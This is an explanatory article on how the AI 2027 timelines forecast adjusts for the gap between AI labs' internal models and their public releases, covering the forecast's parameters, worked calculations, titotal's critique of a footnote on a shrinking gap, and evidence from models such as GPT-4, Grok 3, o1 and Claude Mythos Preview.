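# The gap between AI labs' internal models and their public releases as an adjustment in AI timelines forecasts

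## How the AI 2027 forecast adjusts for unreleased models

An AI timelines forecast estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Forecasters often make one by plotting benchmark scores against model release dates and extending the line. The scores usually come from publicly available models. But AI companies test models before releasing them, and their staff may work with them for weeks or months first, so a company's best internal model may be better than the best one it sells. The internal-external gap is the time between a capability existing inside a lab and the release of a model with that capability. Internal deployment is when a lab's own staff or systems use a model, whether or not the public can use it too.

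The forecast behind AI 2027 explicitly adjusts for the gap between internal and released models. AI 2027 is a month-by-month story of AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In its research supplement on timelines, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder" internally. They forecast the internal date because such a system would speed up AI research as soon as the lab's own researchers had it, whether or not it was released. Their data come from released models, so they subtract a few weeks to get the internal date.

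### The milestone and the two methods

A superhuman coder is an AI that does all the coding of a lab's best engineer, far faster and more cheaply. Specifically, the lab could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the lab's best engineer. Coding includes writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

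Lifland and Jurkovic measure progress towards this using the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In March 2025 the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's data, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 and about every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the faster figure is based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months and gave an 80% chance that the true value is between 2.5 and 9 months.

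The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses two methods. "Time horizon extension" extends METR's time horizon trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need, then adds some months for the system to become fast and cheap enough. "Benchmarks and gaps" starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds an estimated number of months for each difficulty that RE-Bench leaves out, such as very large codebases or work without ready-made feedback. (These "gaps" are differences in task difficulty, not the internal-external gap.) Both methods allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way, and both subtract the internal-external gap.

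### The parameter

Both methods use the same distribution for the gap, a lognormal with an 80% interval of 0.25 months (about a week) to 6 months. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve, so it is always positive and its distribution has a long right tail.

The bell curve is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, √(0.25 × 6), or about 1.2 months. The ends differ by a factor of 24, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(24) ÷ (2 × 1.28), or about 1.24. The mean of a lognormal is its median times e raised to half the square of that standard deviation, which here is 1.22 × 2.16, or about 2.6 months. One draw in ten exceeds six months, and about one in thirty exceeds a year.

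The gap has a median of 1.2 months and a mean of 2.6, and the difference affects how far the adjustment moves the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic run a simulation thousands of times, drawing a fresh value for each parameter, and report the median of the resulting dates. The pseudonymous physicist titotal warns in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that medians of lognormals do not simply add up, and the same is true of subtracting them. If the gap varies independently of everything else, and the arrival dates are spread over many years, subtracting the gap moves the median date by nearly the gap's mean. So the adjustment probably brings the headline date forward by a little over two months, although it is usually described as "1.2 months".

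### Today's gap or the gap at arrival

Lifland and Jurkovic describe this distribution in two ways. In the time horizon extension method, they justify it on the grounds that the current time horizon is an estimate for public models and companies may have better ones internally. In the benchmarks and gaps method, they define it as the lead that internal capabilities will have over public releases "at the arrival of SC" (superhuman coder).

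The subtraction should use the gap between internal and released models at the time the required capability arrives, not the gap in March 2025. If the trend through released models reaches the required level on some future date, the lab will have had that capability internally for as long as the gap at that time. The March 2025 gap gives the right answer only if the gap stays constant. Lifland and Jurkovic assume this by using the same interval for both, but they do not argue for it.

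They also give very little support for the size of the adjustment. The passage on time horizon extension refers to a later one, which repeats the interval and explains the subtraction. Neither passage cites a release history, a statement from a lab or a survey, and neither explains why the interval runs from a week to six months. Other inputs get much more support. For example, Lifland goes through several data sets on falling prices to estimate the time needed to make a superhuman coder cheap and fast. A footnote does give delays for two specific models, a rumoured seven months between the end of GPT-4's pre-training and its release, and one month for Grok 3, but the authors used them in an argument about the speed of the trend and have since withdrawn that argument. The GPT-4 figure would lie just outside the 80% interval.

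Lifland and Jurkovic use the same interval for the gap between internal and public models, but they disagree widely on other parameters. Lifland's median for the time horizon a superhuman coder needs is ten years, while Jurkovic's is a month and a half. The gap estimate seems to be a guess that neither forecaster thought worth much time, though the interval is wide enough to reflect that. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the whole forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

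### A worked example

For clarity, the simplified calculation below replaces distributions with single values. It uses Jurkovic's threshold, assumes a constant doubling time, and leaves out research speedups.

A month and a half of work, at 40 hours a week, is 240 hours. Extending the time horizon from 15 minutes to 240 hours is a 960-fold increase, or about 9.9 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, this takes 44.6 months. The median allowance for cost and speed adds 4 months, for a total of 48.6. Subtracting 1.2 months to adjust for unreleased models leaves 47.4 months from March 2025, so the superhuman coder exists inside a lab in early 2029.

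With Lifland's ten-year threshold, the same calculation requires 16.3 doublings and gives a date in mid-2031. The full model gives earlier dates, mostly because it includes the effect of AI speeding up research along the way.

A lead in months also implies a lead in capability. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, a lead of 1.2 months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(1.2/4.5), or about 1.2. If the public model had a time horizon of 15 minutes, the internal model's would be about 18 minutes. A six-month lead would multiply the time horizon by about 2.5, to about 38 minutes. A lead of one week, the low end of the interval, would increase the time horizon by only about 4%, far too little for METR's measurements to detect.

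The conversion depends on how fast the trend is moving. Lifland and Jurkovic give 45% and 40% weight, respectively, to superexponential growth, which they model as each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In the example, doublings would then take only about 1.6 months by the time the threshold arrives. A lab that was 1.2 months ahead at that point would have a time horizon about 1.6 times the public one, and a lab six months ahead would have one about eight times as long. A lead that is trivial in 2025 can therefore be very large at the milestone, even if it is the same number of months.

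### How much the adjustment matters

The gap has a small effect compared with the model's other inputs. In the worked example, lengthening the doubling time from 4.5 to 4.62 months, a change of less than four days, cancels the median adjustment. METR's estimates of the doubling time differ by months depending on the years included.

The forecast's corrections and revisions give another yardstick. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in how their code interpolated research speedups between the present and the superhuman coder. In one example, the code gave a speedup at the halfway point of 3.06 times the normal pace instead of the intended 1.87. The bug made the median date about nine months earlier. In May 2025, Lifland had revised both methods, chiefly to account for diminishing returns to research, which moved the medians by 15 and 18 months. The shape of the growth curve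 matters as much. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a successor to these methods, reports that the old time horizon extension, with every parameter at its median, gave January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth.

| Choice or error | Effect on the date of the superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Internal-external gap at its median | 1.2 months earlier |
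| Internal-external gap at the top of its 80% interval | 6 months earlier |
| Interpolation bug | about 9 months too early |
| May 2025 revisions to benchmarks and gaps | 15 months later |
| May 2025 revisions to time horizon extension | 18 months later |
| Superexponential instead of exponential growth | 20 months earlier |

Lifland notes that his estimates of each May revision's effect are not precise to within one or two months, because each comes from only 5,000 simulated runs. The median gap is about the size of that noise. The May revisions did not change the gap parameter, and Lifland seems to have had little reason to change it. Only gaps in the tail of the distribution could matter as much as the other modeling choices. A six-month gap would be two thirds the size of the bug's effect, and a one-year gap would exceed it.

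### When not to subtract

The adjustment applies only to forecasts of what exists inside a lab. As titotal points out, METR tested the models when they became public, so a line through those results already estimates when a released model will reach a given level. In the worked example, the estimate for when an ordinary software company could buy a superhuman coder is therefore 48.6 months, without subtracting the final 1.2 months. Subtracting them would give a date when, by the model's assumptions, the system is still unavailable outside the lab.

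Even the 48.6-month figure depends on the assumption that labs will keep releasing their best models much as they did while METR collected its data. If a lab chose to keep its superhuman coder internal, the public release date would depend on that decision, and forecasters could not extrapolate it from past scores.

People who check the forecast against events have the same problem in reverse. Suppose a lab builds a superhuman coder in the month the forecast gives. Public benchmarks will not show it until the lab releases the model, so a correct forecast will look wrong until then. Nobody would notice a gap of five weeks, but a grader could easily mark the forecast down for a gap of six months or more.

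### The later models

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. The model still relies on METR's trend, using it to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for software improvements) that milestone requires.

The AI Futures Project's announcement describes no parameter for the internal-external gap. Its explanation of why the superhuman coder now arrives almost five years later, in December 2031 with median settings, doesn't mention the gap either. It attributes about two years of the delay to weaker effects from early research automation, and about one year each to updated parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of compute for experiments. The model could still include a term for the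 gap, since a term worth a month or two would not show up in a breakdown rounded to whole years, and the announcement is only an overview. The full model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If the new model has no such term and nothing else in it accounts for the gap, its internal dates are late by roughly the size of the gap. That error would be small compared with the five-year delay in the automated coder that results from switching to exponential growth while keeping one forecaster's other settings.

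The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also mentions no gap parameter, but it does distinguish between internal and public models when it grades AI 2027 against events. It finds that progress has run at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in the story. AI 2027 gives separate figures for how much public and internal models speed up AI software research. Earlier gradings compared both figures with a single estimate of the real speedup, but the 2026 update estimates the public and internal speedups separately. It therefore treats the gap as a difference in usefulness at one moment, whereas the 2025 forecast treated it as a delay.

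The update also introduces a new method for forecasting the automated coder, which its authors prefer to time horizons. They estimate how much AI already speeds up coding at the leading companies and how quickly that speedup is growing. Part of the evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who reported a coding speedup of 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times. The authors suspect that staff overestimate the speedup, and one of them uses a present value of 2. Even if the answers are too high, they describe work done with whatever models the lab lets its employees use. A forecast based on them therefore already accounts for internal deployment, and subtracting a gap from it would count the lab's lead twice.

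## What a shrinking or growing gap does to the trend

Subtracting 1.2 months moves the whole trend earlier without changing its speed. This level correction is all a forecaster needs if the internal-external gap stayed the same size while METR collected its data. If the gap shrank or grew during those years, release dates also give the wrong speed, and the forecast needs a slope correction, which changes the estimated doubling time. An error in the slope is usually worse than one in the level because it adds up with every doubling. Lifland and Jurkovic considered a changing gap but got the direction of its effect backwards.

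### The footnote and titotal's reply

In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that accounting for changes in the gap would likely further strengthen the case for superexponential growth, though they included no calculation. The gap seemed to have shrunk from a rumoured seven months for OpenAI's GPT-4 to about one month for xAI's Grok 3. Both delays are measured from the end of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

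In June 2025 titotal replied that the effect runs the other way. If labs held older models back for longer, the older points on METR's graph must move further left than the newer ones to match their internal dates. This stretches the time between them, so the same progress took longer than it appears from the release dates. titotal redrew the graph with a seven-month gap for every model up to GPT-4, shrinking steadily to one month after that. The new curve had a longer current doubling time and bent upward less. titotal also doubted the premise, since GPT-4 had probably improved during the seven months before its release.

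Lifland agreed to drop the argument, and the AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes. In December 2025 the group published a longer *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in which it accepted that the argument was flawed but pointed out that it appeared only in a footnote. The footnote is still online, under a note from the same month: "We now believe this argument was mistaken".

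Dropping it did not change the forecast's numbers. Lifland now thinks superexponential growth deserved more than the 45% he first gave it, but for conceptual reasons that don't depend on release dates. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. He also expects skills such as planning and noticing mistakes to carry over well from one long task to another, so that later doublings come more easily.

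### Deriving the slope correction

Suppose a lab's best model has a one-hour time horizon in January and its successor has a two-hour horizon in July. The internal doubling time is six months. The lab releases the first model after three months, in April, and the second after two, in September. The doubling time measured from public releases is five months only because the release delay shrank by a month.

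More generally, let *t* be the month in which a capability first exists inside the lab, and *g(t)* the gap for that capability. The public date is then *p = t + g(t)*. When internal time advances by one month, the public date advances by one month plus any change in the gap, or *dp/dt = 1 + g′(t)*. So:

public doubling time = internal doubling time × (1 + change in gap per month of internal time)

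In the example, the gap fell by one month over six months, so an internal doubling time of six months became a public one of 6 × (1 − 1/6) = 5 months. A shrinking gap makes the public doubling time too short, and a growing gap makes it too long. Forecasters see the public figure, so they have to divide it by the term in parentheses to recover the internal one. If the gap is constant, the two doubling times are equal and only the level needs correcting.

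### A shrinking gap, using GPT-4 and Grok 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms the rumoured seven-month gap for GPT-4. It came out with the model in March 2023 and dates the end of training to August 2022. For Grok 3, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported a post by Musk saying that pre-training was complete, and a viewer's notes on the launch video, *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, put this in early January 2025. Musk presented the model on 17 February, according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), so the delay was closer to six weeks than to a month.

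This illustrative calculation uses whole calendar months. The internal dates, August 2022 and January 2025, are 29 months apart, and the public dates, March 2023 and February 2025, are 23 months apart. The gap therefore shrank by 6 months, and the public doubling time is 23/29, or 0.79, of the internal one. If the public doubling time is 4.5 months, the internal one is about 5.7 months, or 5.6 if Grok 3's gap is taken as six weeks instead of a month.

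In the previous section's worked example, the 9.9 doublings to Jurkovic's threshold took 44.6 months. At 5.7 months each, they would take 56.2 months. The slope correction adds between 11 and 12 months, while the level correction, using Grok 3's gap, subtracts 1 month. The superhuman coder would arrive inside a lab in early 2030 instead of early 2029.

Six months of shrinkage can move a forecast by almost a year because extending the public trend at 4.5 months per doubling assumes that the gap will keep shrinking at the same rate. Starting from one month, the gap would reach zero in about five months. By the time of the superhuman coder, it would be about minus 10.6 months, which is impossible because the lab would have to release the model before having it.

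A shrinking gap can't fall below zero, so the public trend would eventually have to slow to the internal pace, even if progress inside labs never slowed. Forecasts of when the public will get a superhuman coder therefore need the slope correction too, though they need no level correction.

### A growing gap

If labs start holding their best models back for longer, and the gap grows from 1 month to 6 over 24 months of internal time, the models developed in those 24 months are released over 29 months. The public doubling time is then 29/24, or 1.21, times the internal one. A public doubling time of 4.5 months would mean an internal one of about 3.7 months, and the 9.9 doublings would take 36.9 months instead of 44.6.

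In this case, both corrections make the forecast date for the superhuman coder earlier. The slope correction moves it by 7.7 months, and the level correction moves it by another 6 because the lab has already had the newest public model for six months.

| Gap while the data accumulated | Internal doubling time | Slope correction | Level correction | Net effect on internal date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
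| Constant at 1 month | 4.5 months | none | 1 month earlier | 1 month earlier |
| Shrinking from 7 months to 1 | 5.7 months | 11.6 months later | 1 month earlier | 10.6 months later |
| Growing from 1 month to 6 | 3.7 months | 7.7 months earlier | 6 months earlier | 13.7 months earlier |

All three rows assume a public doubling time of 4.5 months and 9.9 doublings. They correct the level using the gap at the newest data point, whereas the method in the previous section subtracts the gap at arrival. The two methods agree as long as the gap keeps changing at the same rate. In the growing case, the gap at arrival would be 13.7 months, and subtracting that from the uncorrected 44.6 months gives the same internal date, 30.9 months out. But if the gap stops growing, the public trend changes speed, and extrapolating the old trend gives the wrong public date. It is safer to move each model to its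 internal date before fitting the trend, because the internal forecast then doesn't require a guess about future release policy.

Unlike a shrinking gap, a growing one has no natural limit. If labs lengthened the release delay by one month for every month of internal progress, the public doubling time would be twice the internal one. A forecaster who looked only at releases could easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI research.

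### Speed and curvature

The footnote was about curvature, meaning whether later doublings take less time than earlier ones. As titotal notes, a gap that changes linearly doesn't affect curvature. Such a gap multiplies every doubling time by the same factor, so a trend that is exponential in release dates is also exponential in internal dates. If each public doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so does each internal doubling.

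A shrinking gap changes the trend's curvature only if it shrinks faster in some periods than in others. In titotal's redrawn graph, the gap stays constant until GPT-4 and then shrinks, which would make public progress appear to speed up in recent years. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the recent speedup in METR's data, from doubling every 7 months to doubling every 3.5 months, as evidence for superexponential growth. titotal suggests that a shrinking gap would offset this speedup at least slightly.

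The shrinking gap could explain only part of the speedup. If the gap's whole six-month fall happened between the start of 2024 and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, those 14 public months would correspond to 20 internal ones. The doubling time would then rise from 3.5 months to 5, still well below 7. To explain the entire speedup, the gap would have had to shrink by 14 months in that period, twice the delay for GPT-4.

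The footnote's conclusion could still hold if the gap fell quickly in 2023 and then stayed at about a month. The public doubling times would then be too short for the earlier period and correct for the later one, so progress inside labs would have accelerated more than the public trend shows. Establishing this requires evidence of when the gap shrank, and data from two models can show only that it shrank.

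### Short periods are the most exposed

The distortion depends on how large the change in the gap is relative to the period the data cover. A six-month fall in the gap over METR's six years of data is only about 8% of that period, enough to change a doubling time of 7 months to 7.6. The same fall over a year or two would distort the trend much more, and forecasters who expect the recent trend to continue are relying on a period of about that length.

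A doubling time measured over a short period is sensitive to the dates used. A note in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives an example, though it doesn't concern the gap. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a time horizon of 26 minutes, up from 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time is about 7 months counting from Claude's release on 24 February. The note gives about 4 months counting from 1 April, when the forecast came out. That figure looks like a slip, because it assumes 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August. The correct interval is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. Even with that correction, moving the start date by five weeks changes the doubling time by about a month and a half.

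By December 2025 the group had raised its median doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6 months. The illustrative 5.7 months above falls in that range by coincidence. The group did not present its revision as a correction for the gap.

### How much two models can show

The arithmetic for GPT-4 and Grok 3 shows how a slope correction works, but it is poor evidence for how large the correction should be. The two models come from different labs, so the difference in delay may reflect how OpenAI and xAI operate rather than a change over time. A better estimate would need several models from the same lab or, preferably, internal dates for every model that defines METR's trend.

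The end of pre-training is also the wrong starting point for the gap, because later training can add a lot of capability, though it makes little difference on some tests. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. GPT-4 may well have had most of its ability on such questions in August 2022. But METR's tasks require the model to carry out a long series of steps, and exam scores are weak evidence of how much later training helps with that.

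The problem is plainer for Grok 3. In its announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI wrote that the model was still in training and that large-scale reinforcement learning had improved its reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, a test of code generation, Grok 3 scored 57.0% without reasoning and 79.4% with it. Some of that difference comes from letting the model think longer before answering, but the training that taught it to do so came after pre-training. At the launch, Musk told users who wanted a more polished version to wait perhaps a week. The strongest version released in February had therefore existed inside xAI for less than the six weeks since pre-training ended, possibly much less.

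Grok 3's release date is also ambiguous. Paying subscribers got the model in February, and developers got access through xAI's API some weeks later.

If later training accounts for part of each delay, the true gaps were smaller and fell by less, so the slope correction shrinks in proportion. If it accounts for half of each delay, the gap would have fallen from 3.5 months to 0.5. The internal doubling time would then be about 5.1 months instead of 5.7, and the forecast date for the superhuman coder would move 5.8 months later instead of 11.6. If GPT-4 had gained most of its ability at long tasks shortly before release, the gap would hardly have fallen, and the slope would need almost no correction.

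## The case that the gap is short

Lifland and Jurkovic did not explain why they put the median gap at 1.2 months. Others who have argued for a short gap mostly think competition forces labs to release good models soon after they finish training and testing them. A lab that keeps its best model to itself loses sales to rivals, and the longer it waits, the more likely a rival is to release something as good.

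### Competition between labs

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the gap is short in *How useful is the information you get* (2026), a co-written post. He says OpenAI could wait seven months between pre-training GPT-4 and releasing it because it was well ahead. Its lead has since shrunk considerably, and Shlegeris doubts that it could wait that long again. He also points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data.

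That last point is weaker than it seems, because close competition pushes labs to release models but also gives them a reason not to. Shlegeris notes that developers of open-weight models have probably relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can only distill a model if they can get its outputs, so a lab protects its lead by keeping the model internal.

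The argument also depends on the leading lab having close rivals and needing the revenue. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the drawbacks of release to grow for the leader and the benefits to shrink. Before a public release, staff have to build misuse filters and user interfaces, and train the model for jobs such as designing slides, none of which helps a lab automate its own research. A lab that expects to build superintelligence first may also value this far more than extra sales of its current model. Shlegeris accepts part of this. He thinks a company would feel less pressure to release if AI sped up its research enough to put it solidly ahead.

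Competition is a good reason to expect a short gap while several labs are close together. But the AI 2027 forecast depends on the gap when the superhuman coder arrives, and competition is a weaker reason to expect that gap to be short, because a single lab may well have pulled ahead by then.

### When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet

In early 2025, people who followed the labs disagreed about whether the gap was growing. Alex Lintz's post *The Game Board has been Flipped* listed "increased internal deployment" among recent developments that should make people rethink their work on AI risk. One reader asked whether there had been a trend towards long internal-only periods, and thought these periods had stayed the same or become shorter.

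The same reader then brought up a remark that complicates this. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Sonnet's training "was conducted 9-12 months ago". Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by then, one in June 2024 and one in October, and Amodei did not make clear which he meant. The delay between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October one.

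The shorter range seems more likely. Training that took place 9 to 12 months before January 2025 ended by about April 2024, so the longer range would mean that Anthropic finished training the October version before it released the June one. But even two months is longer than the forecast's median, and five months is near the top of its 80% interval.

Amodei also didn't say whether he meant pre-training or all of the training. If he meant pre-training, the true gap was shorter, and the fair comparison is with GPT-4's seven months. Sonnet's two to five months would then fit the reader's impression that delays were shrinking, though this comparison has the same problem as the one between GPT-4 and Grok 3.

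### What an insider knows early

Shlegeris also estimates how much the private information he would get from a job at a frontier AI company would help him make AI go well. His median guess is that it would be about as useful as seeing all the semi-public information about AI, including rumours, from 2.5 months in the future. The company staff he asked gave similar answers, though he did not run a proper survey.

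Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months is about twice the forecast's median gap, but the two figures measure different things. Shlegeris counts three kinds of information: safety work and company attitudes, model capabilities, and algorithms. He thinks the safety information matters most, such as how a company trains its model's character and how colleagues react to signs of misalignment. Capabilities come second, and algorithms have historically mattered least. Someone who cared only about capabilities might value the job at well under 2.5 months.

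Other parts of the definition make his figure too low as an estimate of the gap:

- The job reveals one company's secrets, while the crystal ball covers the whole field. An employee might see their own company's models four months early and learn nothing new about its competitors' models, and Shlegeris would value that at less than four months.
- Shlegeris talks to lab researchers all the time and hears a good deal of gossip. Someone who fits a line to published benchmark scores starts further behind than he does.

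Simply replacing 1.2 months with 2.5 in a forecast would therefore be a mistake. His view of capabilities alone is more relevant. He thinks labs now release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them, so employees don't learn about capabilities much earlier than outsiders. He says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, but he treats o1 and GPT-4 as exceptions from a less competitive time.

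He adds that insiders are often surprised too. ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most staff at American labs expected. These examples show that working at a lab doesn't make someone good at predicting events, but they are weak evidence about the gap. OpenAI's staff could have had a model for months and still misjudged how the public would react to it.

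One commenter on Shlegeris's post objected that people inside a lab think about and work on ideas years before knowing whether they will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but the commenter still found them much more informative than what people post on Twitter. Comparing a lab's internal and public models would not capture this foresight. Even if a lab released everything the day it was ready, its researchers would still have a better idea than outsiders of where the trend was heading.

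### Comparing internal and public models

A direct comparison of capabilities avoids most of these problems. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guesses that at the start of April 2026, the best public models had an 80% time horizon of a bit over an hour and the best internal models had one of a bit under two hours. That difference is less than one doubling, so the internal models were less than 4.5 months ahead at the doubling time Lifland and Jurkovic used. Horizons of 65 and 110 minutes, for instance, would imply a lead of about 3.4 months. The paper gives no argument for these figures, and it suggests that the 80% score increasingly depends on niche tasks that aren't very informative about ordinary software engineering.

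The same author thought Anthropic's best public models might be more useful for engineering than OpenAI's best internal ones. If so, OpenAI could have held its models back for months without affecting the frontier. A forecast about the leading company depends on that company's gap, so an average across labs could be misleading.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also evaluated public models. The report's executive summary is about whether AI agents could run inside a company without permission, and it gives no figure for the difference between internal and public models. The lack of a figure isn't evidence of a small gap, because companies could redact non-public information and METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies.

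Even with a figure, the dates would matter. Suppose the best internal models in mid-March were no more capable than the best models labs had publicly documented by mid-May. Labs would then have documented that level of capability within two months of METR's tests, which would suggest a gap of a few months at most, allowing for how long the models had existed before METR saw them. The gap would not necessarily be zero, because the public models in March could still have been well behind.

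A lab can also document a model before releasing it. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, and still had not released it four months later. But it had announced the model on 7 April and published test results, which Shlegeris cites as a reason outsiders were not far behind. Those results were no substitute for access for a company that wanted to use Mythos, but a forecaster could plot such a model at its announcement and cut the delay to six weeks, as long as the published results included the benchmark behind the trend.

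A later METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), charts Anthropic's internal and public models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to calculate the gap between the best internal model and the best public one for each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 counting a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its public model Fable. Brinton wants to ban labs from using unreleased models for research, so he has no obvious motive to make the gap look small.

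Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. Before the recent acceleration, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year on this index, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures for Mythos. At that rate, 5 points is a lead of 3.9 months. But METR estimates that capabilities have since advanced about twice as fast, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

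| Pace of progress | Points per year | Time to gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | 15.5 | 3.9 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 20.2 | 3.0 months |
| Twice as fast | 31 | 1.9 months |
| 3 times as fast | 46.5 | 1.3 months |

The faster rates suit the period better because all of Brinton's data come from after the acceleration began. With them, the average gap is roughly two months, which is longer than the forecast's median but well inside its 80% interval. This estimate is probably the best numerical evidence for a short gap.

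This estimate is probably too low, though. METR's chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, but a few researchers may have had it earlier. The conversion also treats progress as smooth, but capability arrives one model at a time, and people outside Anthropic waited more than four months for Mythos. The data also cover only one company.

A gap of two months can still distort the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks adding the internal models rules out that reading. Including the most recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

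### What lab staff have said

People at the labs have sometimes described the gap as small. In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told *Fortune* that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*. Murati was explaining OpenAI's safety strategy of letting the public get used to AI as it developed. The Decoder inferred that OpenAI's public models were unlikely to improve significantly in the near future.

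That inference did not hold up. OpenAI released o1 a few months later and, by Shlegeris's account, had been working on it since at least November 2023. Murati may have been right about the finished models OpenAI had at the time, but a listener would not have guessed that the company was developing a new kind of model. Murati also had an obvious interest in presenting the company as open.

More recent accounts from inside the labs suggest a longer gap. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both labs had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no benchmark scores. However, it appeared in late November, two months after Brinton's data end, and the gap may have grown in that time.

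"Far more powerful" could also describe a lead of only a few months. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic's models gain almost 8 points in three months, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

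## The case that the gap is long or will lengthen

People who expect a long gap point to several models that stayed inside a lab much longer than the two-month average. They also argue that labs will have stronger reasons to hold back an AI that can do AI research than they have had to hold back ordinary products.

### Four models that labs had first

The longest delay was for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Reports of Q*, the OpenAI project that led to o1, appeared in November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Shlegeris gets his figure of ten months from these dates. The figure is rough, because OpenAI may have started earlier, and whatever it had in November was probably weaker than the model it released. o1 also came from a new training method, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, so anyone extrapolating from public scores in the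 summer of 2024 had no data on that method.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. A three-person team had started the work a few months before the contest, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced the result in a thread, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, and wrote that the company would not release anything this good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5 came out in August without that capability. Jerry Tworek, also at OpenAI, thought a public release was possible by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

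According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. On 7 April Anthropic published evaluation results but gave access only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes Fable 5 as offering "Mythos-level capabilities" to all customers, with added safeguards. The public therefore got a comparable model three and a half months after staff did. The US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 later in June, and it was still offline at the end of the month, so the wait for lasting access was over four months.

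The fourth model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI gave the problem to an internal model about two weeks before announcing the result, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May without giving a release date for the model. A later public model that was at least as good would put an upper limit on the gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be one, since Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a database of Erdős problems, rated its results ahead of the unit distance one, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Astra came out in early September, so the gap was probably four months at most.

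| Model | Earliest known internal date | First public evidence | General release | Gap to general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | November 2023 | November 2023, reports of Q* | September 2024 | about 10 months |
| Olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | possibly end of 2025 | about 5 months, on OpenAI's estimate |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 3.5 months |
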